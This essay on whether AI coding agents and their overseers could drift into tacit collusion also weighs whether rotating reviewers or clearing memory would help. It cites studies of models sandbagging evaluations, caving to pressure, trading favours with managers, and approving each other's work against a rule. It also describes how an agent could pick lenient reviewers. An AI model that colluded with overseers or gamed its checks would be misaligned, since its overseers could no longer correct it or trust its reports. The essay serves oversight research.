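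That figure assumes the agent keeps its notes. The engineer's approval doesn't immediately change the model, so without notes the agent would have no record of the deal the next morning. If the company clears the notes at random on one day in five, the limit falls to about 28. The engineer would still remember the deal and could type it back in, but only into a file that the company can read.

Companies also retire models on announced dates. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. In theory, two selfish parties can't sustain a deal if they know when it will end. But until the announcement, the end could come at any time, which is the case the formula covers. The dates aren't always firm either, as OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days when users protested.

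Retiring the model may not end the relationship. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business workspaces move to the newest models automatically, and customers can keep some older ones only for a limited transition. If the notes stay in place, the engineer keeps working with an agent that has the same records but runs on a new model. Little changes for her, but for the old model the relationship continues only if the prospect of its successor's approvals affects what it does now.

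### What could the agent give or withhold?

The most obvious favour the agent can do the engineer is to save her time. She might need an hour to read a large change line by line, but five minutes to read the agent's summary. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents already take such shortcuts, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper also describes research in which people preferred and trusted models that were readier than human judges to endorse their conduct. So the agent could also flatter the engineer, for instance by calling her reviews thorough when it drafts the team's weekly report.

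The agent gives up almost nothing by doing these favours, so they are unusually easy to enforce. Its temptation to cheat depends on what it gives up, while the engineer cares about what the favour is worth to her. If the agent gains 100 from a hidden finding and loses 1 by doing the favour, a continuation factor of about 0.09 is enough to sustain the exchange, even with a finding on only one day in ten. The factor must be much higher for a worker who has to stay late to repay an engineer.

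But the agent probably writes clear summaries for strict reviewers too, so the engineer gains nothing by being lenient. If she approves a change without reading it because the summary is good, that is closer to the soft capture of a regulator who uses a firm's own estimate to save work. The agent's deference to its overseer is just as indiscriminate. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model "Are you sure?", with no new information and nothing offered in return, changed its answer in 4 to 11 per cent of cases.

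A deal can exist only if the agent is willing to hold something back from a strict overseer. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on evaluations to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. An agent that did slower or sloppier work after every strict review would be using the same ability for a different purpose. The result shows that a model can do this, but not that it would think to, or that it would do so selectively for months.

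### Does the agent gain anything after today?

An AI system wants something in the relevant sense if its present choices depend on what will happen later, whether or not it has feelings about it. If the agent's choices depend only on whether the engineer approves today's change, its continuation factor is zero however good its memory is, because nothing that happens between them tomorrow affects what it chooses today.

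The company may unintentionally give the agent a longer-term goal. Suppose its standing instructions are to complete as many tasks as possible this quarter. The agent rereads them every morning, so the goal lasts as long as the instructions do, and a lenient reviewer helps the agent pursue it every day. Wanting to meet the target would then be enough motive for a side deal. Apollo found that goals in a model's instructions significantly influenced whether GPT-5 behaved deceptively.

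A model might also care about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in Apollo Research's standard tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. In some transcripts it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely, and in others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman think it most likely grew out of the model's efforts to work out how to score well during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

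The agent's stake could be much larger if the company passes the engineer's approvals to the AI developer as training data. Each lenient approval would then reinforce whatever the agent had done, both in this model and in later ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's models will have a large influence on how their successors behave. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models sometimes describe those successors as future versions of themselves. An agent that wanted to preserve a habit its developer disliked would have a reason to value lenient approvals well beyond its own retirement.

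In the transcripts, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model trying to keep training from reinforcing bad actions has a reason to avoid them, and perhaps even to prefer a strict reviewer who will catch them. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, but they did not find a case of this. The reasoning they describe also did not concern winning over a particular overseer. A lasting interest in leniency seems the hardest of the conditions to take for granted in an AI system.

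### Can each tell whether the other kept its side?

In some ways this is easier than in the factory. The agent can read every approval and comment, and it can keep notes on months of them without the gaps in a person's memory. The engineer can see at once whether the summaries are still useful and how long her reviews take.

Neither the agent nor the engineer can easily see why the other acted as it did. If the agent doesn't know that its change was faulty, it can't tell a favour from an honest approval. If the agent's work gets worse, the engineer doesn't know whether it is retaliating for a strict review, struggling with a harder task or running on an updated model. She can't rely on the agent's explanation either. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied models that made decisions in pairs and found that their answers about who was responsible had little connection with how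 they had compromised.

The written record also helps the company detect a side deal, because the agent, unlike a person, has to store its side of the deal somewhere to act on it next week. But the note could look innocent. "The reviewer prefers short summaries and doesn't need the full test log" might be a fair record of a busy person's preferences, or it might be the entire side deal. To find out, the company would have to compare the agent's work for this engineer with its work for others.

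### Could either of them end the relationship?

The engineer can reject the agent's changes or ask for a different tool. The threat would be believable if another agent were nearly as good. The agent can't resign or have her dismissed, whereas the manager in Acemoglu's four conditions for implicit collusion can dismiss the auditor. The agent's best alternative would be to work less well for her. If the company judged the engineer by how much code her team delivered, she could then lose a bonus or even her job.

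An agent that works badly also attracts attention, and the company may replace it, ending the deal and the agent's gains from it. AI developers train models to help whoever is giving the instructions, so an engineer who turns strict will probably find the agent as helpful as before. In that case, the agent can't use worse work as a threat. Its helpfulness may be the main obstacle to a side deal, although the company can't be sure that it extends to every situation.

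The engineer's threat may also be weak because people become attached to models. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and wrote that the old model had helped with anxiety and depression. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, a petition to bring it back reached almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*.

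*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, traced them to two causes. Some people had built the model into their work and felt they had lost a tool, while others saw it as a companion and grieved for it. OpenAI's sudden removal of users' choice of model turned these grievances into a protest about fairness. The coding agent's engineer would more likely belong to the first group.

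### Why attachment isn't a side deal

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o got nothing from the model in return. It was just as warm to users who never signed a petition, and it would have stayed as warm to the campaigners if they had stopped. The campaign was also public, and most of the campaigners had no duty to report on the model to anyone.

Attachment can nevertheless produce lenient reports. An engineer who would miss the agent has something to lose if the company replaces it, much as an auditor has a rent to protect, so she might omit a fault from her reports that would count against it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal.

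Leniency that comes from a deal between selfish parties should weaken as a known last day approaches. An engineer who is attached to the agent has no reason to become stricter then, and may be most protective when the company is deciding whether to keep it. If reports about an agent became more generous just before the company decided whether to retire it, attachment would be a better explanation than a deal.

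A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries gives some sense of how common such attachment is. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of these relationships don't sound very deep. In most countries, young people more often rated AI companionship medium than high or low. Almost half of Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland.

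People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey couldn't show which caused the other. It is a rough guide to how readily people form these ties. It covered teenagers and young adults, few of whom check an AI system's work for an employer. An engineer who reads an agent's errors every day may see the agent quite differently.

### Do models repay what their partners do?

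In a side deal, each party's conduct must depend on what the other did before. Researchers have tested this in AI models with repeated games that economists use on people. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games with a fixed number of rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games where two players had to settle on a common plan. An unspoken deal requires some of this coordination, since neither side can state the terms. But these models are several generations old.

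*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varies between companies' models and from one generation to the next. So the engineer couldn't assume a new model would treat her as the old one did.

Habit also seems to matter more than retaliation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that all five models it tested responded more strongly to their own last move than to their partner's, although the gap was small for Claude. Four of them still cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, while Qwen cooperated less. Similarly, in a different task, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found that models moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do but showed little of the give and take seen in human pairs.

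We also can't use the human experiments on bribery and rotation to estimate how often models would collude. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma with the 20 to 50 per cent typically found in studies of people. Every model either cooperated far more than people do or didn't cooperate at all.

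Bad conduct spreads between models too. In a long-running simulation of businesses that deal with one another by email, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that the odds of an improper reply were 1.65 times as high if any of the trading partner's last five messages had been improper. For a model that would otherwise misbehave in 10 per cent of its replies, this means a rate of about 15 per cent. The result held after accounting for the model's own earlier misconduct. An overseer who overlooks one instance of misconduct might therefore encourage more, although answering one improper email with another is far from keeping a bargain.

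#### Sellers that keep prices high

Price collusion provides the clearest evidence that models can reach an understanding without anyone telling them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models that set prices for competing sellers kept those prices above the competitive level, and innocuous phrases in their instructions changed how far above. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews other research in which firms run by models with lasting memory divided several markets between them, even without a way to communicate directly.

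Two sellers are in a simpler position than an agent and an overseer because they do the same job, can see each other's prices, and are already instructed to make a profit. The engineer and the coding agent offer each other different things and have to work out what each is worth. A case described by Affonso, which *Institutional AI* also reviews, is somewhat closer to theirs. An online platform and its sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the weaknesses of AI shopping assistants. Consumers lost money, although the platform and the sellers had made no agreement. This suggests that parties with different roles can develop an arrangement at a third party's expense without agreeing to it, but neither the platform nor the sellers were supposed to report on the other.

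### Can models trade favours with a supervisor?

Models offer such trades readily but are bad at keeping them. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put models in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every model decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into a shared fund. A manager, also a model, could see what each model had contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend tokens to reward or punish individuals. Every five rounds the group voted on who should be manager, and candidates could send private messages to voters.

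This gave workers something to trade, because a manager needed votes to keep the job. When the job brought no extra pay, only the Claude and Qwen models offered to trade votes for rewards. When it paid a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, and Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns. GPT-4o made no such offers in either case. The salary therefore led to more deal-making, as one would expect if the models were following their instructions to maximise earnings.

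But of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to outcome, the parties kept only 18 per cent. Voters broke 39 per cent of them and managers 33 per cent. Votes came only every five rounds, which left few later chances to reward a kept promise or punish a broken one, so a selfish player had reason to break its word. The coding agent and the engineer would have hundreds of such chances. The study also used fairly old models and ran each condition only five times, so the exact rates may not mean much.

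Several models were slightly less honest when the manager punished anonymously. In groups where everyone could see who had been punished, Claude and GPT-4o never promised a contribution that they didn't make. With anonymous punishment, they made such promises in 2.0 and 2.4 per cent of messages, respectively. DeepSeek made none in either condition. With so few runs, these differences are too small to support a conclusion.

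*SocialGym* (2026) includes a game that is closer to bribery. Merchants carry bags that may contain contraband, and a sheriff decides which bags to search. A merchant can offer a bribe, which the sheriff receives only by letting the bag through. Models played both roles in 135 games with 1,620 bags. Of the bags that came with a bribe, 85 per cent held contraband, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Yet the sheriffs searched 53 per cent of the bags with a bribe and 55 per cent of those without.

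A sheriff who was only looking for contraband should have searched far more of the bribed bags. Some sheriffs may have skipped searches because of the money, or they may have failed to notice that a bribe was a warning sign. It is impossible to tell which from the search rates alone. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-4B, searched 84 and 64 per cent of the bribed bags, and they were also the most successful sheriffs.

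#### An auditor that can't be hired

More capable models seem hard to tempt with an obvious inducement. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models play an auditor at a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. After the model gave its own estimate, somebody told it, without new evidence, that the figure was too high or too low. Wang ran 9,050 of these challenges on twelve model configurations.

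A challenge from the auditor's superior significantly shifted the estimates in nine of the twelve configurations. Pressure from the client's finance chief for a figure closer to the company's own had much less effect. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gave way to him, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave way in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

In some trials, the finance chief or the superior added a hint about the auditor's career. The finance chief mentioned that the company would soon be recruiting and had been impressed by the auditor's work. The models then changed their estimates less than before and described the hint as a threat to their independence.

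This is encouraging, but Wang was offering a job as a company accountant, which a language model can't take. The hint also closely resembles the examples in auditing textbooks. A side deal between an engineer and a coding agent would build up through hundreds of ordinary approvals, none of which would look like a bribe. The models' response to their superiors and colleagues may be more relevant. The models gave way to people who seemed to have no stake in the outcome, and an AI overseer might see an agent that has been pleasant and useful for six months as that kind of colleague.

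### Two models that stopped insisting on evidence

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested a setup closer to these daily approvals. Two copies of a model each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. They were allowed to accept only after seeing the other's complete log, a record of every tool it had used. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message could hold only 200, so a model that followed this rule had to reject everything. However, a model earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the true quality of the work. Since the work was usually sound, accepting it earned more points on average.

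New models rejected at first, but in many pairs both partners eventually began to accept based on a summary. Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted it under different conditions. Cahyono used 15 such histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both partners accepted in the rounds that followed.

| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
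|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward and told both models | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Took 10 points for each improper acceptance, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Took the points and sent an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Stopped the reward and erased both memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behaviour, and memory kept it going after the rewards stopped. One Gemini model wrote that following the rule strictly had led to failure in the past, added "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted.

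Cahyono calls this collusion, and some of the pairs had explicitly agreed to relax the rule. But each model's leniency didn't depend on receiving leniency in return. Cahyono showed this by stopping the reward and replacing one partner with a fresh copy that had no memory of the earlier rounds. The new copy never accepted anything, so in a self-enforcing deal the remaining partner would have stopped accepting. But the remaining GPT-6-Luna models still accepted in 73 per cent of their verdicts, the DeepSeek models in 99 per cent and the Gemini models in 56 per cent.

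The newcomer had some influence: GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often with it than with their former partners. If the reward continued, the experienced partner also influenced the newcomer. Within five rounds, both partners were accepting again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced partner, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. In DeepSeek pairs, both partners were always accepting by then, with or without an experienced partner. Cahyono's explanation is that the experienced models had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence, whoever sent it.

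The same could happen to the coding agent. If the engineer approves changes without the full test log for six months, the notes will fill up with examples of approved changes that had no log. The agent may then stop producing logs for anyone, including a strict successor. This requires no exchange of favours, and the agent needn't care what happens next quarter. It would be acting on memory of past leniency rather than on the hope of future leniency that sustains a side deal between people.

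Cahyono also tested whether the models would cover up real faults for each other. In the last set of runs, the complete logs could be delivered, and one model's work contained deliberate errors. Partners that had been accepting each other's work without looking at it now read the logs and rejected the faulty code in 133 of 135 cases.

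## What would rotation achieve when the monitored agent is an AI?

Rotation would end a coding agent's relationship with one engineer, but the same model would keep working with everyone else. While a factory worker has one engineer at a time, an AI model may have thousands of overseers on the same day, and some of them will change jobs before their companies change models. In this respect, the model resembles the firm in De Chiara and Schwarz's theory. That firm meets a new expert every period but can still reward leniency, because later experts see how it treated earlier ones.

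The comparison holds only if the copies of a model behave like one firm. A firm's owners collect the profit from every deal, so they lose money whenever any expert turns strict. Each running copy of a model works on its own task. If its choices depend only on that task, the copy is a short-lived player, however long the model stays in use. Any claim about whether a current model's choices depend on what happens to its other copies is conjecture.

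### What can a new overseer find out?

Suppose the company assigns a different engineer every day and nobody ever returns. The agent has a stake, U, of 100 on one day in ten. Its continuation factor is 0.992, the figure for a model that the company keeps for 125 working days on average. It promises a favour worth b to every engineer who hides a finding. If it breaks a promise, later engineers hear about it with probability r and are strict from then on. With p as the chance of a finding, the agent keeps its promise if

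b ≤ r × βp(U − b)/(1 − β).

If word always gets round, the agent can credibly promise up to 93, the same as with one permanent engineer. If the chance of word getting round is one in ten, it can credibly promise up to 55, and if the chance is one in a hundred, up to 11. Even occasional gossip could therefore restore a good part of the credibility that the agent lost through rotation.

An agent that works with many people at once needs less gossip to support a promise. If 100 engineers review it every day and all of them would turn strict on learning that it broke a promise, breaking one puts 100 times as much at risk. A 1% chance of exposure then supports a promise of 93. The formula gives this result if the agent's copies act as one player, but nobody has measured r for an AI system.

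Gossip is also risky for the engineers. If each person who knows about a deal has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is 63 per cent. But a colleague may pass on the terms of a deal without realising there is one, because "It goes much better if you don't ask for the full test log" sounds like a normal tip about software.

The agent's notes can also record the terms of the collusion. An engineer who takes over an agent inherits its notes file, including any entry about what the last reviewer accepted. In Cremer's theory of ongoing organisations, newcomers learn the custom because they overlap with older colleagues. A notes file could pass it on even if the company replaced the whole team on the same day, although the company could read the file too.

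A model's general reputation does not depend on a message. One worker's conduct at a factory reveals little about a different worker at another, but two copies of a model are likely to treat people similarly. An engineer could therefore learn from people at other companies what to expect of the model, or find out for herself by being strict one week and lenient the next.

This similarity also helps the principal. The company can give copies of the agent identical tasks, have some reviewers act strictly and others leniently, and compare the work that follows, which the factory owner could not do with one worker. If the agent works equally well for both kinds of reviewer, a new engineer has nothing to gain from the agent's reputation. None of the experiments described so far shows a current model doing better work for lenient human reviewers.

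### Four things the company could change

The company can replace the reviewer, whether that is an engineer or an AI model. It can also clear the agent's memory of its reviewers or change how it assigns tasks to them.

| What changes | What the change removes | What it leaves | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The pair's future together | The agent's notes, its reputation and its other reviewers | The agent's usual mistakes |
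| The AI overseer | The old overseer's memory | The agent's memory, and any bias that both overseers share | How reliable the old overseer was |
| The agent's memory of its reviewers | Its ability to repay a particular person | The reviewer's memory and the agent's training | What each reviewer needs for good reasons |
| The assignment of tasks | The agent's power to choose a lenient reviewer | Deals between partners who meet by chance | Expertise in a particular part of the code |

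#### Replacing the person

If only the engineer changes, the agent still remembers what worked with the last one and may try it on the next. In Cahyono's pairs of models, an experienced partner often drew a newcomer into the same improper approvals while the reward continued. Those newcomers were also models, so a person might be harder or easier to win over.

A new engineer also knows less about the agent. An engineer who has supervised it for six months may know that it tends to skip a certain kind of test and mention this only in the last line of a summary. The newcomer has to rely more on the summaries, so rotation makes soft capture more likely even though it makes a side deal less likely.

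Suppose a new supervisor misses an extra 20 faults in every 100 during the first month and then catches up. On average, the company would miss about 7 extra faults in 100 if it rotated supervisors every three months, and fewer than 2 if it rotated them once a year. Rotating every three months is worthwhile only if pairs that stay together for a year hide at least 5 more faults in 100 than pairs that stay together for three months.

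#### Replacing one AI overseer with another

A company that uses an AI model as the overseer can replace it in seconds with a new copy of the same model. The copy has no memory of earlier favours, but it may judge the agent's work the same way the last one did. If the agent is also a copy of that model, the overseer may be lenient even without a deal.

Language models that judge text tend to score their own output higher than other work that people rate as equally good. Some of this preference would probably carry over to the work of another copy, which is not quite the overseer's own output but usually reflects the choices the overseer would have made.

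Rotation among copies wouldn't remove this bias, as the condition for a side deal shows. A supervisor who loses a reward s by being lenient needs a favour worth at least s. If the supervisor already leans towards approval by an amount a, the favour needs to be worth only s − a. Once a is larger than s, the supervisor is lenient without any favour. Rotation still lowers the continuation factor, β, but the agent no longer needs a future with this supervisor to get leniency.

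Copies may also overlook the same faults. Suppose an overseer misses one fault in five, always of the same kinds, and the agent's shortcuts are of those kinds. Every new copy will miss them too. A different model that also misses one fault in five, but has unrelated blind spots, would catch four fifths of the shortcuts. Real models will fall between these two cases, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

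Cahyono's results suggest that switching to a fresh copy can still help. Once the reward had stopped, fresh copies never took up their predecessors' habit of accepting work without the full log. A new copy can therefore remove a habit that the old one picked up on the job, but not a preference that was there from the start. If the circumstances that produced the habit continue, the new copy may develop it too.

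Switching to a different model should do more, but the company's record of how often the old overseer was right would not apply to the new one. The company can rebuild much of that record by having the new overseer review a few hundred changes with known faults. This is far easier than testing a new engineer, who would realize it was a test after the first dozen.

#### Clearing the agent's memory

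An agent can't return a favour to the engineer who approved its work last week if it can't recognise her. Scientific journals keep referees anonymous for the same reason. The company could hide reviewers' names from the agent and delete its notes about people every night, but keep its notes about the code.

The agent might still reward its reviewers as a group by working better for all of them after a lenient week. But with fifty reviewers, each one's own leniency would account for only about a fiftieth of the favours she received. If being lenient left her worse off by 1, the agent would have to give every reviewer favours worth 50 to make up for it. If the favours were worth less, she would do better to stay strict and benefit from her colleagues' leniency.

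Anonymity may not last, since an engineer can sign her comments, and an agent may recognise someone who always complains about the same thing. Deleting notes would also erase legitimate requests. An engineer who works on payments may have good reason to want extra tests, and she would have to ask for them again every morning. Notes about people are also hard to separate from notes about code, because an entry such as "changes to this module need only a short summary" could be either.

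Cahyono's improper approvals ended when both memories were gone and the reward had stopped. Erasing memories may achieve much less if the reward remains, since new DeepSeek pairs soon began making improper approvals on their own. If a company erases its agents' and reviewers' memories but still rewards them for finishing quickly, the improper approvals will probably return.

Clearing the notes also leaves whatever the model has learned in training, including any lesson from past approvals about what reviewers let through.

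#### Changing who reviews which task

In many software teams, whoever writes a change chooses who reviews it. An AI agent that can do this could get faulty changes approved without a side deal. Suppose one engineer in ten approves 90 per cent of faulty changes and the other nine approve 10 per cent. If the company assigns reviewers at random, 18 per cent of faulty changes get through, but if the agent always chooses the lenient engineer, 90 per cent do. An agent trained to win approval could learn to choose her without remembering any favour or planning to return one.

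Random assignment removes this choice and makes each pair meet less often. A deal is still possible with an engineer who happens to be assigned to the agent often enough, and some changes will go to engineers who don't know that part of the code. The company could draw at random from the three or four engineers who know it, but each of them would then see the same agent more often.

The agent must also have no access to the assignment system. In Madagascar's customs service, brokers got around a random draw by paying IT staff who could interfere with it. A coding agent that can edit the company's internal tools may be able to manipulate the assignments without anyone's help.

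### Evaluators inside AI companies

The longest-lasting new pairings may be between AI companies and the people who check them. Here the company is the agent, because its staff could reward a lenient report, and the public or the government is the principal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

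In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would create a Commerce Department regulator to set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

How long an evaluator may stay seems to be an open question. Amodei's September outline of the plan sets no maximum, and its use of the word "ongoing" suggests a long stay. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, doesn't mention tenure either, though it quotes Celeste Maloy, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, promising "an outside set of eyes". When Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded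 evaluator, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

#### What would the evaluator lose?

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or the government. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Having this much other business together in theory makes a side deal easier to sustain, but it doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient.

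A fixed term would help only if the evaluator had no chance of another. Suppose an evaluating firm earns $1 million a year more from a developer than it could elsewhere, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Under a five-year contract that can't be renewed, the firm has about $4.5 million to lose by annoying the developer at the start of the first year, but only $1 million at the start of the last. If there were an even chance of renewal each time, it would still have about $4.6 million to lose at the start of the last year.

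Moving individual evaluators to other clients wouldn't change these sums, because the firm would keep the contract. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reports while the plants still chose and paid their auditors. American developers may soon choose their auditors too. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

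A draft bill from Anthropic would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but on its own it wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator the next year.

An evaluator can also have something to lose without being paid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it has not accepted money from AI companies. But it needs access to their models and staff to do its work, and a developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes several METR reviews over the previous year, so Anthropic and METR have a continuing relationship.

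METR's most recent report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), doesn't look like the work of an evaluator who is keeping quiet. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from it, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured in advance the right to disclose this. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check that reason, but they know that something is missing, whereas the factory owner who receives a lenient report never learns that anything was left out.

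#### How short could a stay be?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. If a newcomer needs six weeks to learn how a company works, an eleven-week stay leaves less than half the time for useful checking. In a two-year stay, those six weeks would take up about 6 per cent of the time.

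The shortage of evaluators also limits rotation. Anthropic names METR, Accenture and the evaluation group SecureBio, and is in early talks with several others. If a few organisations rotated among a few developers, each would expect to return, so a developer could still promise to reward it later. Scarcity also protects evaluators, because a developer that drives one away may struggle to find another that the public trusts.

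Rotation would do little about the evaluators' own use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens to use an AI model, presumably one of Anthropic's, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly to analyse data. If the next team of evaluators used the same model to go through the company's records, they would still depend on that model's analysis of the evidence. They could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, if Anthropic let a competitor's system process its records.
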